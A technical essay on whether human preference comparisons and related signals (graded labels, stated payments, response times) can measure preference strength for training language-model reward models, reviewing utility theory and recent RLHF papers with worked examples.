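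The statistician L. J. Savage gave an example similar to the earlier one of a poem, its corrected copy and an unrelated poem. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony, and still can't after a bell is added to the bicycle, although the child immediately prefers a bicycle with a bell to one without. In Baccelli and Mongin's version, the child leans towards the pony over the plain bicycle and towards the better bicycle over the pony. This version alone doesn't rule out a utility scale, because the pony could be midway between the bicycles, with a link that gives 0.52 for a utility difference of one unit and 0.99 for two. But that link would also have to fit every other pair of items on the scale. If the child is evenly split between the plain bicycle and the pony, no link can work.

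He and Natenzon study a model that allows for these effects by dividing the difference in utility by a distance:

P(a, b) = *F*((u(a) − u(b)) / *d*(a, b))

*F* is an increasing link function and *d*(a, b) measures how different the two items are. The distance *d* must satisfy the triangle inequality, so the distance between two items can't exceed the total distance through a third. This is the moderate utility model. For the rectangles, the larger distance would be about 2.4 times the smaller one, whether *F* is logistic or normal. Thurstone's model with correlated impressions is a special case in which *d* is the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions.

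They prove that a finite set of choice probabilities fits the model if and only if it satisfies moderate transitivity. Under this condition, if a person chooses *a* over *b* and *b* over *c* at least half the time, the probability that she chooses *a* over *c* is greater than the smaller of those two probabilities, unless all three are equal. Moderate transitivity is weaker than strong transitivity, and the rectangle, lottery and frog examples all satisfy it. But with five items and no tied probabilities, it permits fewer than one in 17 of the orderings that weak transitivity permits.

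The model can predict choices well without showing how strong the preferences are. He and Natenzon note that choices among a finite set of items don't determine the utilities *u*, the distances *d* and the function *F* uniquely. Their proof fits any moderately transitive probabilities with evenly spaced utilities by putting all the remaining variation into the distances, so the order of the utilities is meaningful but their spacing isn't. He and Natenzon call the utility difference divided by the distance "strength of preference", but this ratio measures how reliably a person chooses. It can be very high for a minor correction to a poem, because a person may almost always choose the corrected version while only slightly preferring it.

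To recover the spacing, a developer would need separate information about the distances. She might calculate them from the responses' embeddings, but the utilities would then depend on the method she chose. A simpler option is to compare only pairs that are about equally hard to judge. Independent answers to the same question may come close to meeting this condition, but edited copies would need to be left out or analysed separately. Choice probability is more likely to depend only on utility difference in such a set of pairs than in a whole preference dataset.

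### Utility from choices between gambles

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed another way to obtain cardinal utilities, which uses choices between gambles and does not require those choices to vary. Suppose a person prefers Paris to Rome and Rome to a camping trip. We set the utility of Paris to 1 and that of camping to 0, then offer her either Rome for certain or a gamble between Paris and camping. If she is indifferent when the chance of Paris is 0.7, Rome's utility is 0.7. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, she always chooses the gamble with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

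In the first method, the person's choice is random, whereas in the second, the outcome is random but the person may choose the same gamble every time. Debreu, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (published online in 2013), treats these as separate situations, a "stochastic act of choice" and "stochastic objects of choice".

The two scales can disagree. Suppose she chooses Paris over Rome 70% of the time and Rome over camping 70% of the time. The choice-probability scale then puts Rome at 0.5, midway between camping at 0 and Paris at 1, while the gambles put it at 0.7. Neither set of choices has to be mistaken, because she might dislike risk and so demand a high chance of Paris before she gives up a guaranteed trip to Rome.

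Davidson and Marschak gave conditions under which the scales agree for gambles with two equally likely outcomes. The person must compare the gambles themselves as well as their outcomes. She must choose Paris over an even-chance gamble between Paris and camping as often as she chooses that gamble over camping, and the same must hold for every other pair of outcomes. She must also have no preference about which even-chance event decides the gamble. Together with the quadruple condition and continuity, these requirements put each gamble midway between its outcomes on the choice-probability scale, so its utility is the average of theirs, as expected utility requires.

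If the scales agree, choice probabilities and gambles put any two gaps in the same order. P(a, b) is at least P(c, d) exactly when the person chooses an even-chance gamble between *a* and *d* over one between *b* and *c* at least half the time, because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) is equivalent to u(a) + u(d) ≥ u(b) + u(c). The experiment at Stanford used gambles to compare gaps, but it never offered the students sure outcomes, so it couldn't test whether choice frequencies put those gaps in the same order.

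For more general gambles, Ryan describes a 2008 result by John Dagsvik, which adds two conditions to Debreu's. One of them, strong independence, concerns mixing every option with the same additional option. Suppose P(a, b) is at least P(c, d). If we replace each of the four options with a gamble that gives that option half the time and a trip to Oslo otherwise, the first probability must still be at least as large as the second. The same must be true for any other mixing proportion. Under Dagsvik's conditions, a single utility scale both orders the choice probabilities and satisfies expected utility. Ryan proves that strong transitivity can replace the quadruple condition in this result.

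It is unclear whether people meet these conditions. Ryan cites an experiment in which 24 people answered the same 28 questions about gambles on three consecutive days. Most violations of the independence rule behind expected utility came from people who changed their answers between days. This suggests that some apparent violations are noise around expected-utility choices, although Ryan also cites studies that suggest otherwise.

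### Whether the scale measures preference strength

Even if every condition of Davidson and Marschak's theorem held, Baccelli and Mongin would deny that the resulting scale measures preference strength. They argue that the meaning of a utility difference comes from the conditions used to derive it. The quadruple condition concerns how often a person makes certain choices, not how much better she finds one item than another. The theorem therefore proves only that there are numbers whose differences have the same order as the choice probabilities.

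They raise the same objection to von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, following a 1957 argument by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. The theory's conditions concern choices between gambles, so its utility differences describe a person's attitude to risk. Agreement between the two scales would be some evidence, though not proof, that they measure preference strength. The scales come from quite different kinds of choice, so their agreement would be a surprising coincidence if neither reflected how much the person valued the outcomes.

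Baccelli and Mongin allow that extra assumptions could connect utility differences to preference strength. For choice probabilities, the obvious assumption is that people choose more reliably when they care more about the difference, which is the idea behind Fechner's approach. Researchers can test this psychological claim by comparing choice frequencies with another measure of strength. The objection therefore applies to anyone who treats the theorem as sufficient on its own, but not to someone who tests the connection as a hypothesis.

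They also make a more general objection. Economists use models of random choice for people who have no settled preferences, or who have them but make mistakes when choosing. Baccelli and Mongin think it would be strange to credit such people with a precise ordering of preference differences. This seems convincing for people with no settled preferences, but less so for people who make mistakes. The prisoners often misjudged the rectangles, even though the rectangles differed in area by definite amounts. A person could likewise have definite preferences and make more mistakes when two options are close in value.

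Of the methods Baccelli and Mongin examine, only choices between exchanges pass both of their tests, because they involve real choices and are about differences in preference. Their example comes from a 1955 paper by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet. A woman who owns a toaster and a waxer can trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she chooses the first trade, she prefers the waffle iron to the toaster by more than she prefers the blender to the waxer. The comparison doesn't depend on chance or on how often she would repeat her choice.

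Suppose an annotator can correct either a spelling error in one answer or dangerous medical advice in another, but not both. She would almost certainly correct the medical advice. Her choice shows which correction she considers the larger improvement, even though she would make either one without hesitation if it were offered alone.

Choices of this kind have practical problems. The annotator needs a reason to answer carefully, and some comparisons would require her to choose which of two answers to make worse. Baccelli and Mongin argue that laboratory experiments on gambles face similar difficulties. They also suggest a rule that infers comparisons between changes for the worse from the corresponding improvements, so that experimenters don't have to ask about them. Luce and Suppes wrote in 1965 that they knew of no experiments that had tried to measure utility differences in this way.

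## Direct measures of preference strength

To test whether choices reveal how strongly people prefer one response to another, researchers need a measure of strength that doesn't come from the choices. They can ask annotators how much better the chosen response is, or how much they would pay for the improvement. They can also record how long annotators take to decide.

### Graded labels

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, describes over a million comparisons in which annotators also graded their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better". A reward model trained on the helpfulness choices without the grades scored the chosen response higher in 79% of held-out pairs with the top grade, and in 67%, 60% and 55% of those with each lower grade in turn. Annotators also agreed with one another more often when the two responses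 differed more. In the study of personalised answers described earlier, people repeated "much better" choices more often than "slightly better" ones.

These results fit Fechner's idea that people choose more reliably when the difference is larger. However, "significantly better" could mean that a difference is important or only that it is obvious. If annotators partly use the grade to report how sure they are, we would expect higher grades to go with more predictable choices.

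Annotators also use the grades differently. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people grade each pair on a six-point scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie. Agreement on the raw grades was only 0.49, measured with a version of Cohen's κ that penalises large disagreements most, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They then kept the three most similar grades for each pair and dropped pairs where even those were far apart, which raised κ to 0.84. Some of this increase is automatic, since removing the grades that disagree would raise agreement even if the annotators had graded at random.

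The average grades had a correlation of 0.90 with another direct measure, the difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings on a five-point scale. But annotators gave these ratings just before they made the comparison, so many probably chose a grade consistent with them. The comparison did add some detail, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

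### Margins, weights and soft labels

Llama 2's developers used the grade as a margin, *m*, in the loss for each comparison:

−log σ(*d* − *m*)

"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" trains reward models with the loss −log σ(*d* − *m*), where *d* is the winner's score minus the loser's and *m* is a margin that depends on how strongly the annotator preferred the winner. It tests margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades of preference, from strongest to weakest, and a smaller set of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If the difference an annotator perceives is *d* plus logistic noise, then σ(*d* − *m*) is the probability that she perceives a difference greater than *m*. In the larger set, "slightly better" has a margin of 1, so the loss treats that label as evidence that the difference exceeds 1. It ignores the evidence that the difference isn't very large, which comes from the annotator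 not choosing a higher grade. A model with thresholds at 1 and 2 would account for both by giving "slightly better" a probability of σ(*d* − 1) − σ(*d* − 2).

Wang and colleagues proposed using the grade as a weight instead:

−*m* log σ(*d*)

Giving a "much better" comparison three times the weight of a "slightly better" one in the loss has the same effect as entering the first in the dataset three times and the second once. A developer could also convert each grade to a soft label, such as 0.75 for "slightly better" and 1 for the top grade, and train on the soft-label loss given earlier.

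Suppose that 80% of annotators choose A over B and that everyone gives the same grade, whichever response they choose. The table shows the score difference that best fits these labels under each method.

| Method | Everyone says "slightly better" | Everyone gives the top grade |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Margin of 1 or 3 | 2.15 | 4.10 |
| Weight of 1 or 3 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Soft label of 0.75 or 1 | 0.62 | 1.39 |

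The margin makes the score difference depend on the grade, but the logistic function then no longer gives an accurate choice probability. For a difference of 4.10, it gives 0.98, although only 80% of annotators choose A. The weight doesn't change the fit for this pair, but when the model can't fit every pair, it gives pairs with higher grades more influence.

Weights also matter when annotators who prefer A and those who prefer B give different grades. If 60% of annotators find A slightly better and 40% find B much better, an unweighted fit puts A ahead by 0.41. With weights of 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", A totals 0.6 and B totals 1.2, so B is ahead by 0.69. The weighted fit is closer to comparing average utilities than to counting votes, but it assumes that "much better" is worth exactly three times as much as "slightly better".

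Neither method improved accuracy by much. The small margins raised the average accuracy of Llama 2's helpfulness reward model from 62.5% to 63.0%, and the large ones raised it to 62.9%. The large margins helped most on pairs with the top grade and slightly reduced accuracy on pairs with the lowest. They also pushed the scores towards two extremes, which *Llama 2* warns could affect reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit diminished with scale.

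Wang and colleagues compared the losses on the same 6,766 pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench was 91.5% both for training on choices alone and for training with a margin, and 92.7% for weighting. When they started from a model already trained on helpfulness ratings, accuracy was 92.7% for choices alone, 93.0% with a margin and 93.7% with weighting. These accuracies suggest that grades can help a model learn which response is preferred, but not that the differences between its scores measure the strength of the preference.

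A developer can also set margins without giving each grade a number. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses judgements about which of two preferences is stronger, much like Suppes and Winet's choices between trades. Suppose the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, and the model currently scores C 1.2 higher than D. The margin for A over B is then 1.2. The algorithm treats this number as fixed during each update, because otherwise it could reduce the loss by scoring D above C. Annotators need only say which preference is stronger, so they don't have to agree on what "much better" means.

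### When a grade becomes a forecast

A soft label of 0.75 trains the model to predict a choice probability of 0.75, so it turns a report of preference strength into a probability. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) defend this step in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* by assuming that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. Binary choices, labeled 0 or 1, meet this condition if the annotators are a random sample of the population, because the average label then estimates that share.

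The average grade given to a response needn't match the share of people who prefer it. If 99% of people prefer a sentence with a small error corrected, most of them may call the correction "slightly better", and the average label will be about 0.75. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. An annotator who follows this instruction should give the correction the top grade, since nearly everyone would prefer it. The label can then match the share, but it becomes a prediction of how many people would prefer the response and no longer measures how much better the response is.

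Liu and colleagues appeal to the wisdom of crowds to explain why such forecasts could be right on average. Francis Galton reported in 1907 that when 787 people guessed the weight of an ox, their average guess was within a pound of the true weight. Averaging works when the errors cancel, but it can't remove an error that most annotators share.

If the assumption holds, finer labels contain less noise. Suppose 80% of the population prefers the first response. A single binary label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. With a middle option of 0.5, annotators could instead give 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove that training on such labels reduces how much noise a model can fit.

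Their experiments with simulated annotators support this result. The researchers took the true choice probabilities from an existing reward model and drew labels whose average matched them. A small Llama model reached 76.7% accuracy on RewardBench when trained on binary labels and 81.0% when trained on labels with five levels. A small Gemma model reached 82.4% and 85.8%, respectively. Because the simulation guaranteed that the average label matched the choice probability, it can't show whether this holds for people's grades.

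### What binary labels leave undetermined

Whitfill and Slocum argue that developers need to know how strong preferences are because improving a chatbot involves trade-offs between prompts. When they tracked 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run, the average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts ended higher than it started. Developers can't tell from binary labels which of these increases were worth accepting.

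No algorithm trained only on binary labels can always select the most preferred of the available models, however many labels it has. The proof uses two chatbots and two prompts. The first chatbot responds better to the first prompt, and the second chatbot responds better to the second. Two developers agree on this, but one cares more about the first prompt and so prefers the first chatbot, while the other cares more about the second prompt and prefers the second chatbot. Their binary labels are identical, so an algorithm would have to select the same chatbot for both developers, which would be the wrong choice for one of them.

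The theorem assumes that each label records the true preference without randomness, so it doesn't apply to choice frequencies. If each developer chose more reliably on the prompt she cared about more, repeated choices could distinguish the two developers even though they preferred the same responses. Whitfill and Slocum's objections to choice frequencies, described earlier, are separate from the proof.

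The theorem is also about a guarantee that covers every possible set of preferences and available models. If one available model gives the best response to every prompt, a ranking of the responses is enough to identify it.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum measured preference strength by asking five labellers for their willingness to pay, the largest amount they would be happy to spend to replace the worse response with the better one. Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, has over 25,000 judgements of responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The labellers said giving an amount took 6–10% longer than only choosing the better response.

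The amounts look sensible in the paper's two examples. A labeller gave a value of 6.34 to replacing the error message "#NAME?" with a list of common data structures. The value was only 0.13 for replacing an accurate explanation of the nuclear family with a more formal and informative one.

A model can learn from these amounts by minimising

(*d* − *w*)²

where *d* is the better response's score minus the worse one's and *w* is the stated payment. A second theorem shows that, with payments for every pair of responses to every prompt, training in this way selects the most preferred model. It assumes that payments are accurate and that each extra dollar is worth the same to the person paying.

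Whitfill and Slocum then compared a version of DPO trained on payments, which they call cardinal DPO, with ordinary DPO trained on choices. On held-out pairs, cardinal DPO's squared error in predicting payments was 55.92% lower. This shows that a model could partly predict the payments from the text, so they weren't just noise. The result is weaker evidence against Bradley-Terry scores, because cardinal DPO was trained to minimise this error and ordinary DPO was not.

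Squared error also depends on the scale of the scores. If the payments for three improvements are 1, 2 and 3 and the score differences are 2, 4 and 6, the differences are exactly proportional to the payments, but the mean squared error is 4.7. Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the payments to match the spread of Bradley-Terry scores, but the scores from a particular DPO run can still be too large or too small overall. A fairer test would rescale each model's scores before measuring the error, or use a correlation.

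They also argue that Bradley-Terry is wrong because the histogram of payments has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution. But the logistic distribution in Bradley-Terry describes the noise in judgements of a single pair. Across different pairs, the true gaps between responses can have any distribution, depending on which responses the developer collects. Testing the noise would require repeated payments for the same pair, and the training data contain only one labeller's answer for each.

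Stated payments have their own errors, because nobody had to hand over any money and people may overstate what they would pay. Economists call this hypothetical bias. Whitfill and Slocum think the difference is usually not large, citing a 2005 review by James Murphy and colleagues. If a labeller doubled every amount, only the unit would change, but if she exaggerated more for improvements that sounded serious, the relative gaps would also be wrong.

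A dollar is also worth more to some labellers than to others, so the researchers divided each person's payments by their standard deviation. This gives every labeller's payments the same spread, but as with rescaled scores, that doesn't show that the labellers care equally strongly. The researchers also tried a version in which labellers valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1, so some of the values aren't prices. It is also unclear whose benefit a payment represents. A labeller who doesn't have diabetes might pay little for a correct answer about insulin, even if she thinks it is vital for the person who asked.

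### Training on stated payments

The most direct test of the payments used simplified chatbots that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could judge each chatbot as a whole. For each prompt, labellers compared the responses and stated a payment. They then said which chatbot they preferred. With one label per prompt, ordinary DPO favours the chatbot that wins on more prompts, while cardinal DPO favours the one with the larger total payment.

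Cardinal DPO selected the preferred chatbot in 90.3% of 401 cases and ordinary DPO in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where cardinal DPO was right 92% of the time and ordinary DPO 33%. These figures exceed 100% in total because the researchers counted a tie as correct for both. Excluding the 12 implied ties, cardinal DPO was right in 32 cases and ordinary DPO in four. This is good evidence that payments contain information about strength that a count of wins does not, because the labellers' final judgement was a choice rather than another payment. However, the researchers had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after seeing promising results, which may have made the difference look larger than it is.

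The second experiment used a reward model to provide the true utilities. Cardinal DPO learned from the exact difference in reward between two responses, while ordinary DPO learned only which response had the higher reward. The policy trained with cardinal DPO achieved an average reward about 50% higher than the one trained with ordinary DPO. The experiment shows how useful preference strength would be if a developer could measure it perfectly, but human payments are a much noisier measure.

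In the third experiment, the researchers used both methods to train policies on the real CardinalPrefs data. The table shows how often each policy favoured the better response in held-out pairs. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged how important each improvement was and whether it was mainly in substance or style.

| Held-out pairs | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
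| Weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Improvements of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Improvements of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

This pattern would be expected if payments direct training towards larger improvements and away from style. However, both methods' accuracy was close to chance, and the differences depended heavily on the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With a tenth of the original penalty weight, the unweighted figures were 50% for ordinary DPO and 65% for cardinal DPO. With 2.5 times the original weight, both were 34%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a chatbot's answers with GPT-4's, both chatbots lost nearly every time, although cardinal DPO's win rate of 5.9% was 55% higher in relative terms than ordinary DPO's 3.8%.

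### How decision time can reveal strength

People usually decide faster when they have a clearer preference. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed to explain quick decisions, explains why. A person accumulates evidence about two options, starting from zero. On average, the evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate *r*, the difference in value between the two. It also fluctuates at random. She chooses A when the evidence reaches an upper barrier at *a* and B when it reaches a lower barrier at −*a*. A more cautious person has barriers further from zero, so she is slower but makes fewer mistakes.

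In Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, the researchers use a simple version of this model with two known results:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*ar*))

average decision time = *a* tanh(*ar*) / *r*

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which approaches 1 as its input grows. When *r* is zero, the average time is *a*². The choice probability follows the Bradley-Terry formula with a score difference of 2*ar*. The table uses *a* = 1 and gives times in the model's own units.

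| Score difference | Choice probability | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 0.99999 | 0.17 |

Doubling the score difference from 6 to 12 barely changes the choice probability but halves the decision time. Decision time could therefore measure preference strength where choices are nearly unanimous and choice frequencies provide very little information about it.

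When *a* is 1, *r* equals the average choice (counting A as +1 and B as −1) divided by the average decision time. If *a* is unknown, the same calculation gives *r*/*a*, so decision times have a unit problem, just as choice frequencies do. For example, a person with barriers twice as far apart appears to have preferences half as strong.

Response time may also overstate the strength of a preference between similar items. An annotator comparing a poem with a misspelt copy would presumably choose quickly, even though the correction matters little to her.

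The drift-diffusion model assumes a particular kind of noise. Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer showed in *Time Will Tell* (2021) that response times can reveal a preference under much weaker assumptions. Suppose that a person's perceived difference in utility between A and B varies around the true difference, with errors that average zero, and that she answers faster when the perceived difference is larger. If at every moment she is at least as likely to have already chosen A as B, and at some moments more likely, then A's utility must be higher, whatever the distribution of the errors.

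Choice frequency alone can't guarantee that the option someone chooses more often is better on average. Suppose A seems better to her by 1 unit on 60% of occasions and B seems better by 4 units on the other 40%. She chooses A more often, but B is better by 1 unit on average. Her response times are a warning sign, because she chooses B faster and so is more likely to have chosen B than A early on. If A had instead seemed better by 4 units and B by 1, she would be more likely to have chosen A than B at every moment, and the theorem would apply.

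The proof uses the fact that if perceived differences above every size threshold are at least as likely to favour A as B, the average perceived difference can't favour B. This establishes which option is better, but not by how much. Estimating how much better requires a further assumption about how decision time depends on preference strength, such as the drift-diffusion formula.

### Correcting for errors in predicted times

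A reward-model dataset usually has one choice and one decision time for each pair, so a developer can't directly calculate a pair's average choice or average decision time. She could train a second model to predict the average decision time, *t*, and then choose *r* to minimise (*Y* − *rt*)², where *Y* is +1 or −1. But an error in *t* then causes an error in *r*. For example, if the predicted time is 20% too low, the estimated *r* is 25% too high.

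Sawarni and colleagues reduce this problem with what they call an orthogonal loss:

(*Y* − (*T* − *t*)*r*₀ − *rt*)²

*T* is the observed decision time, and *r*₀ is a rough first estimate of *r*, which can come from an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. The middle term uses the observed time to correct errors in the predicted time. Suppose the true *r* is 1.5, the first estimate is 1.2, and the predicted time is 20% too low. The simpler loss then gives an estimate of 1.88 for *r*, while the orthogonal loss gives 1.58. The remaining error is proportional to the error in *r*₀ times the error in *t*.

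If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the drift-diffusion model is correct, the variance of the estimate from choices alone provably grows exponentially with the size of the true reward. The variance from the orthogonal loss, which also uses response times, grows much more slowly. For a single pair with a Bradley-Terry score difference of 1, the variance formulas imply that response times reduce the number of comparisons needed by only about 15%. With a score difference of 6, choices alone require about 34 times as many comparisons as the orthogonal loss.

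The orthogonal loss also gave lower errors in experiments with simple reward functions, neural networks and the Pick-a-Pic collection of generated images. However, the researchers simulated all the response times in these experiments with the drift-diffusion model. Pick-a-Pic contains real images and prompts, but the researchers simulated both the choices and the response times from another reward model's scores.

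The recorded time for a comparison includes the time an annotator spends reading the prompt and both responses, as well as the time spent deciding. In the model, the time not spent deciding is called non-decision time. Longer responses increase it, regardless of which response is better. Sawarni and colleagues show that small errors in estimating non-decision time have little effect on the orthogonal loss, but for two long responses it could make up most of the recorded time.

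### Ranking comparisons by strength

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) assume only that, among similar comparisons by the same annotator, a faster choice usually indicates a stronger preference. They don't specify an exact relationship between decision time and strength. Their method ranks each group of comparisons by speed and trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the faster ones. Comparing each annotator only with themselves prevents a naturally quick annotator from seeming to have stronger preferences than a slow one.

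The training loss applies the Plackett-Luce model to comparisons instead of responses. It also adds an artificial item with a fixed value of 0 at the bottom of every ranking, so that each chosen response should score higher than the rejected one. Suppose an annotator makes one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds, and the model gives them score differences of 1.7 and 0.5. The probability of the observed ranking is

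e^1.7 / (e^1.7 + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1)

which is about 0.42. If the model had given the larger score difference to the slower choice, the probability would be only 0.17. With a single comparison in the group, the loss is exactly the Bradley-Terry loss, so a developer can include comparisons that have no strength information. In larger groups, the score differences also have to explain the ranking of the comparisons, so they may no longer equal the log odds of a choice.

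To measure how well a model recovers preference strength, Kaufmann and colleagues introduce the Pearson distance correlation. It is the correlation, across pairs of items, between the absolute difference in true utility and the absolute difference in predicted utility. Doubling every predicted utility or adding a constant to all of them does not change it. The measure ignores the sign of each difference, so a model that reversed the whole order but kept the spacing would still score 1. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy as well.

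A high correlation between true and predicted utility gaps doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned much beyond the order of the items. Suppose the true utilities of A, B and C are 2, 1 and −1, and a model that has learned only their order spaces them evenly at 2, 1 and 0. The true gaps for A−B, B−C and A−C are 1, 2 and 3, and the predicted gaps are 1, 1 and 2, so the correlation is 0.87. The measure also requires the true utilities, which researchers usually know only in simulations.

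In their synthetic experiments, Kaufmann and colleagues simulated choices and response times, and gave each group of comparisons its own typical speed. ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's performance with 61–83% as much data, and did better on accuracy and the distance correlation, with the largest advantage when the times contained no noise. Shuffling the times among comparisons reduced its performance, so the benefit came from the times and not just from the new loss. A method that assumed a fixed formula linking time to strength did worse than Bradley-Terry when speeds varied between groups, even though that formula had generated some of the data.

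Kaufmann and colleagues then tested three real signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of chatbot responses: each annotator's response time, whether the annotator called the preference "slight" or "clear", and how many of the four agreed. The response times were not useful. The researchers suggest this was because annotators also had to record grades, reasons and separate judgements for different qualities, so the response times did not show how long the choice itself took.

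Stated grades improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points over Bradley-Terry, which could easily have been chance. Annotator agreement improved it by 3.0 points and matched Bradley-Terry with about 30% fewer pairs. But agreement measures the share of annotators who chose each option, not how strongly any of them prefers it. It also requires several judgements of each pair, so a developer who normally collects one label per pair would need more labels overall.

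The researchers also trained policies for three simulated robots and a simulated driving task. Here the strength signal was the true difference in total reward between two clips of behaviour, taken from the simulator. ResponseRank generally produced more accurate reward models and better policies than Bradley-Terry, but with only five runs per setting, many differences were within the margin of error.

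## Which interpretation each use of the output assumes

Some uses of a reward model, such as drawing several responses to a prompt and keeping the highest-scoring one, require only the order of the responses, not a measure of preference strength. Other uses depend on the sizes of the gaps between scores, or on accurate choice probabilities.

### Choosing the best of several responses

Sun, Shen and Ton propose order consistency as the goal of reward modelling. A reward model is order-consistent if the response with the higher true utility always gets the higher score. Its scores are then an increasing function of the true utilities, but the differences between scores can fail to match the differences in utility.

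Nobody observes the true utilities, so a developer can only compare the model's order with annotators' choices. Sun, Shen and Ton assume that annotators choose the better response at least half the time, and more often when the difference in utility is larger. The logistic and normal links satisfy this assumption, as do many others. The true order then predicts the more likely choice for every pair, so it agrees with annotators' choices at least as often as any other order. A developer can therefore aim to predict as many choices as possible without trying to get the probabilities right, which may be harder.

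The formal guarantee in the paper has little practical use. It ensures that a model orders 90% of pairs correctly only if the model agrees with at least 99.94% of annotators' choices. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so no model could meet this condition on labels like theirs. The simpler argument above doesn't require such close agreement, but it assumes that one true order underlies everyone's choices.

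If only order matters, a developer can replace Bradley-Terry with the classifier described earlier, which predicts from one response at a time whether it won. A classifier that correctly identifies both the winner and the loser puts them in the right order, so the chance of misordering a pair is at most the chance of an error on the winner plus the chance of an error on the loser. The classifier doesn't need paired inputs, so Sun, Shen and Ton could use decision trees as well as neural networks.

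The experiments compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. An existing reward model supplied the true utilities and simulated the annotators. Each trained reward model then picked the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, and the experiments measured how much the true utility improved.

The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry, and their advantage held for training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, though Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The simulated choices followed the logistic formula exactly, so Bradley-Terry usually did worse despite being the correct model for the data. This supports the claim that a developer can find good responses without accurate choice probabilities, although real annotators may make different kinds of mistakes from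 the simulated ones.

### When the sizes of the gaps matter

An order is enough if the developer can choose the best response to each prompt separately, but it may not be enough if she has to choose between whole policies. Suppose a baseline policy's responses to two prompts both score 0, policy X's both score 1, and policy Y's score −0.5 and 3.

| Measure | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1 | 1.25 |
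| Win rate against the baseline | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Win rate against each other | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Y has the higher average score, but X beats the baseline more often. The logistic function explains the difference. Y's score of 3 gives it a 0.95 chance of winning on one prompt, only 0.22 more than X's, while its score of −0.5 gives it a 0.38 chance on the other. The order of the scores doesn't determine which average is higher. If we lowered Y's best score from 3 to 2, the order would be the same, but Y's average would fall to 0.75, below X's.

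The free constant for each prompt does not affect the comparison, because it adds equally to both averages. It does matter if a developer keeps the highest-scoring tenth of all responses in a dataset.

Order is insufficient for the same reason in the gamble described earlier, and in the trade-offs between prompts that Whitfill and Slocum's theorem concerns.

If the scores measure utility on one scale, with the same noise scale for both prompts, Y is better on average. Its win rate against the baseline is lower only because a large improvement adds no more to a win rate than one just big enough to win reliably. If the score of 3 is high because the improvement was easy to notice, as with the spelling error, the average score exaggerates Y's advantage. A developer who trains a policy to maximise expected score therefore needs cardinal scores whose gaps measure the benefit she cares about.

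Win rates have a different weakness: they depend on the opponent. Policy X does better than policy Y against the baseline but loses to Y in 53% of direct comparisons. A developer who reports only the win rate against the baseline would therefore recommend X over Y.

### A formula that covers both objectives

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, express both objectives in one formula. The developer chooses a policy to maximise

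average of Ψ(P(*y* over *y*′)) − τ × (divergence from the starting policy)

Here *y* is a response from the policy being trained, and *y*′ is a response from a fixed comparison policy. P is the probability that people choose *y* over *y*′, and Ψ is a non-decreasing function that sets how much each probability is worth. The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and τ is the penalty weight.

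If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, standard training corresponds to making Ψ the log odds. The log odds of *y* over *y*′ are then the score of *y* minus the score of *y*′. Averaging over *y*′ subtracts the same number from every response's score, which doesn't change the best policy. Maximising expected score therefore also maximises the expected log odds of winning. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), leaves the probability as it is, so it maximises the expected probability of winning.

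The table shows how much the objective rises when a choice probability increases by 0.09. The last column uses the logarithm of the probability, which matters for combining rewards.

| Change in choice probability | Log odds | Probability | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.10 | 2.40 | 0.09 | 2.30 |
| 0.50 to 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 2.40 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

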